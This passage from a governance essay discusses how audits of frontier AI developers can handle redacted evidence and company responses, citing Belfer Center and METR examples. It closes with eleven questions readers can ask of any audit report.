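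A regulator or parliament may be able to compel disclosure. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Officials would need technical staff to interpret the material and might be unable to explain their conclusions in public. But they could require a company to respond to a finding, which publication often fails to achieve. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations. For 154 of them (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific, proportionate response attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly.

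Redaction statements take so little effort that every audit can include one. In its assessment of four companies, METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR made a narrower statement in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, saying that it tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced it but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

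The most informative report would give two conclusions, one from the published evidence alone and one from everything the auditor saw. An auditor might write: "The published data suggest a rate between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one. With the redacted evidence, we think it is most likely about double." The gap between the two shows how much the reader is taking on trust. METR came close to this in its review of the February risk report, when it said what it would have concluded from Anthropic's evidence alone. A developer may object if the gap itself reveals a secret, but the auditor can still say whether the redacted evidence raised or lowered its concern.

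### Questions to ask of any audit report

A reader can use these questions without technical training. If the report does not answer one, the reader can ask the auditor, and should treat the point as unverified until there is an answer.

1. Which version of the model did the auditor examine, and is it the one that customers or staff use?
2. Who created, selected and supplied the data behind each main finding?
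3. Did the auditor get the same result on data that the developer had not chosen or seen?
4. Which situations did the tests cover, and does the conclusion go beyond them?
5. Did the auditor fix its comparisons, controls and thresholds before seeing the results?
6. What did the auditor request but not receive, and what reason did the developer give?
7. How many records are missing, and how bad could the result be if all of them were unfavourable?
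8. Which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, and what would the auditor have concluded without it?
9. Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could edit or block the report?
10. Could another team repeat the work, and what access would it need?
11. What has the developer changed because of the findings, and has anyone outside the company checked?
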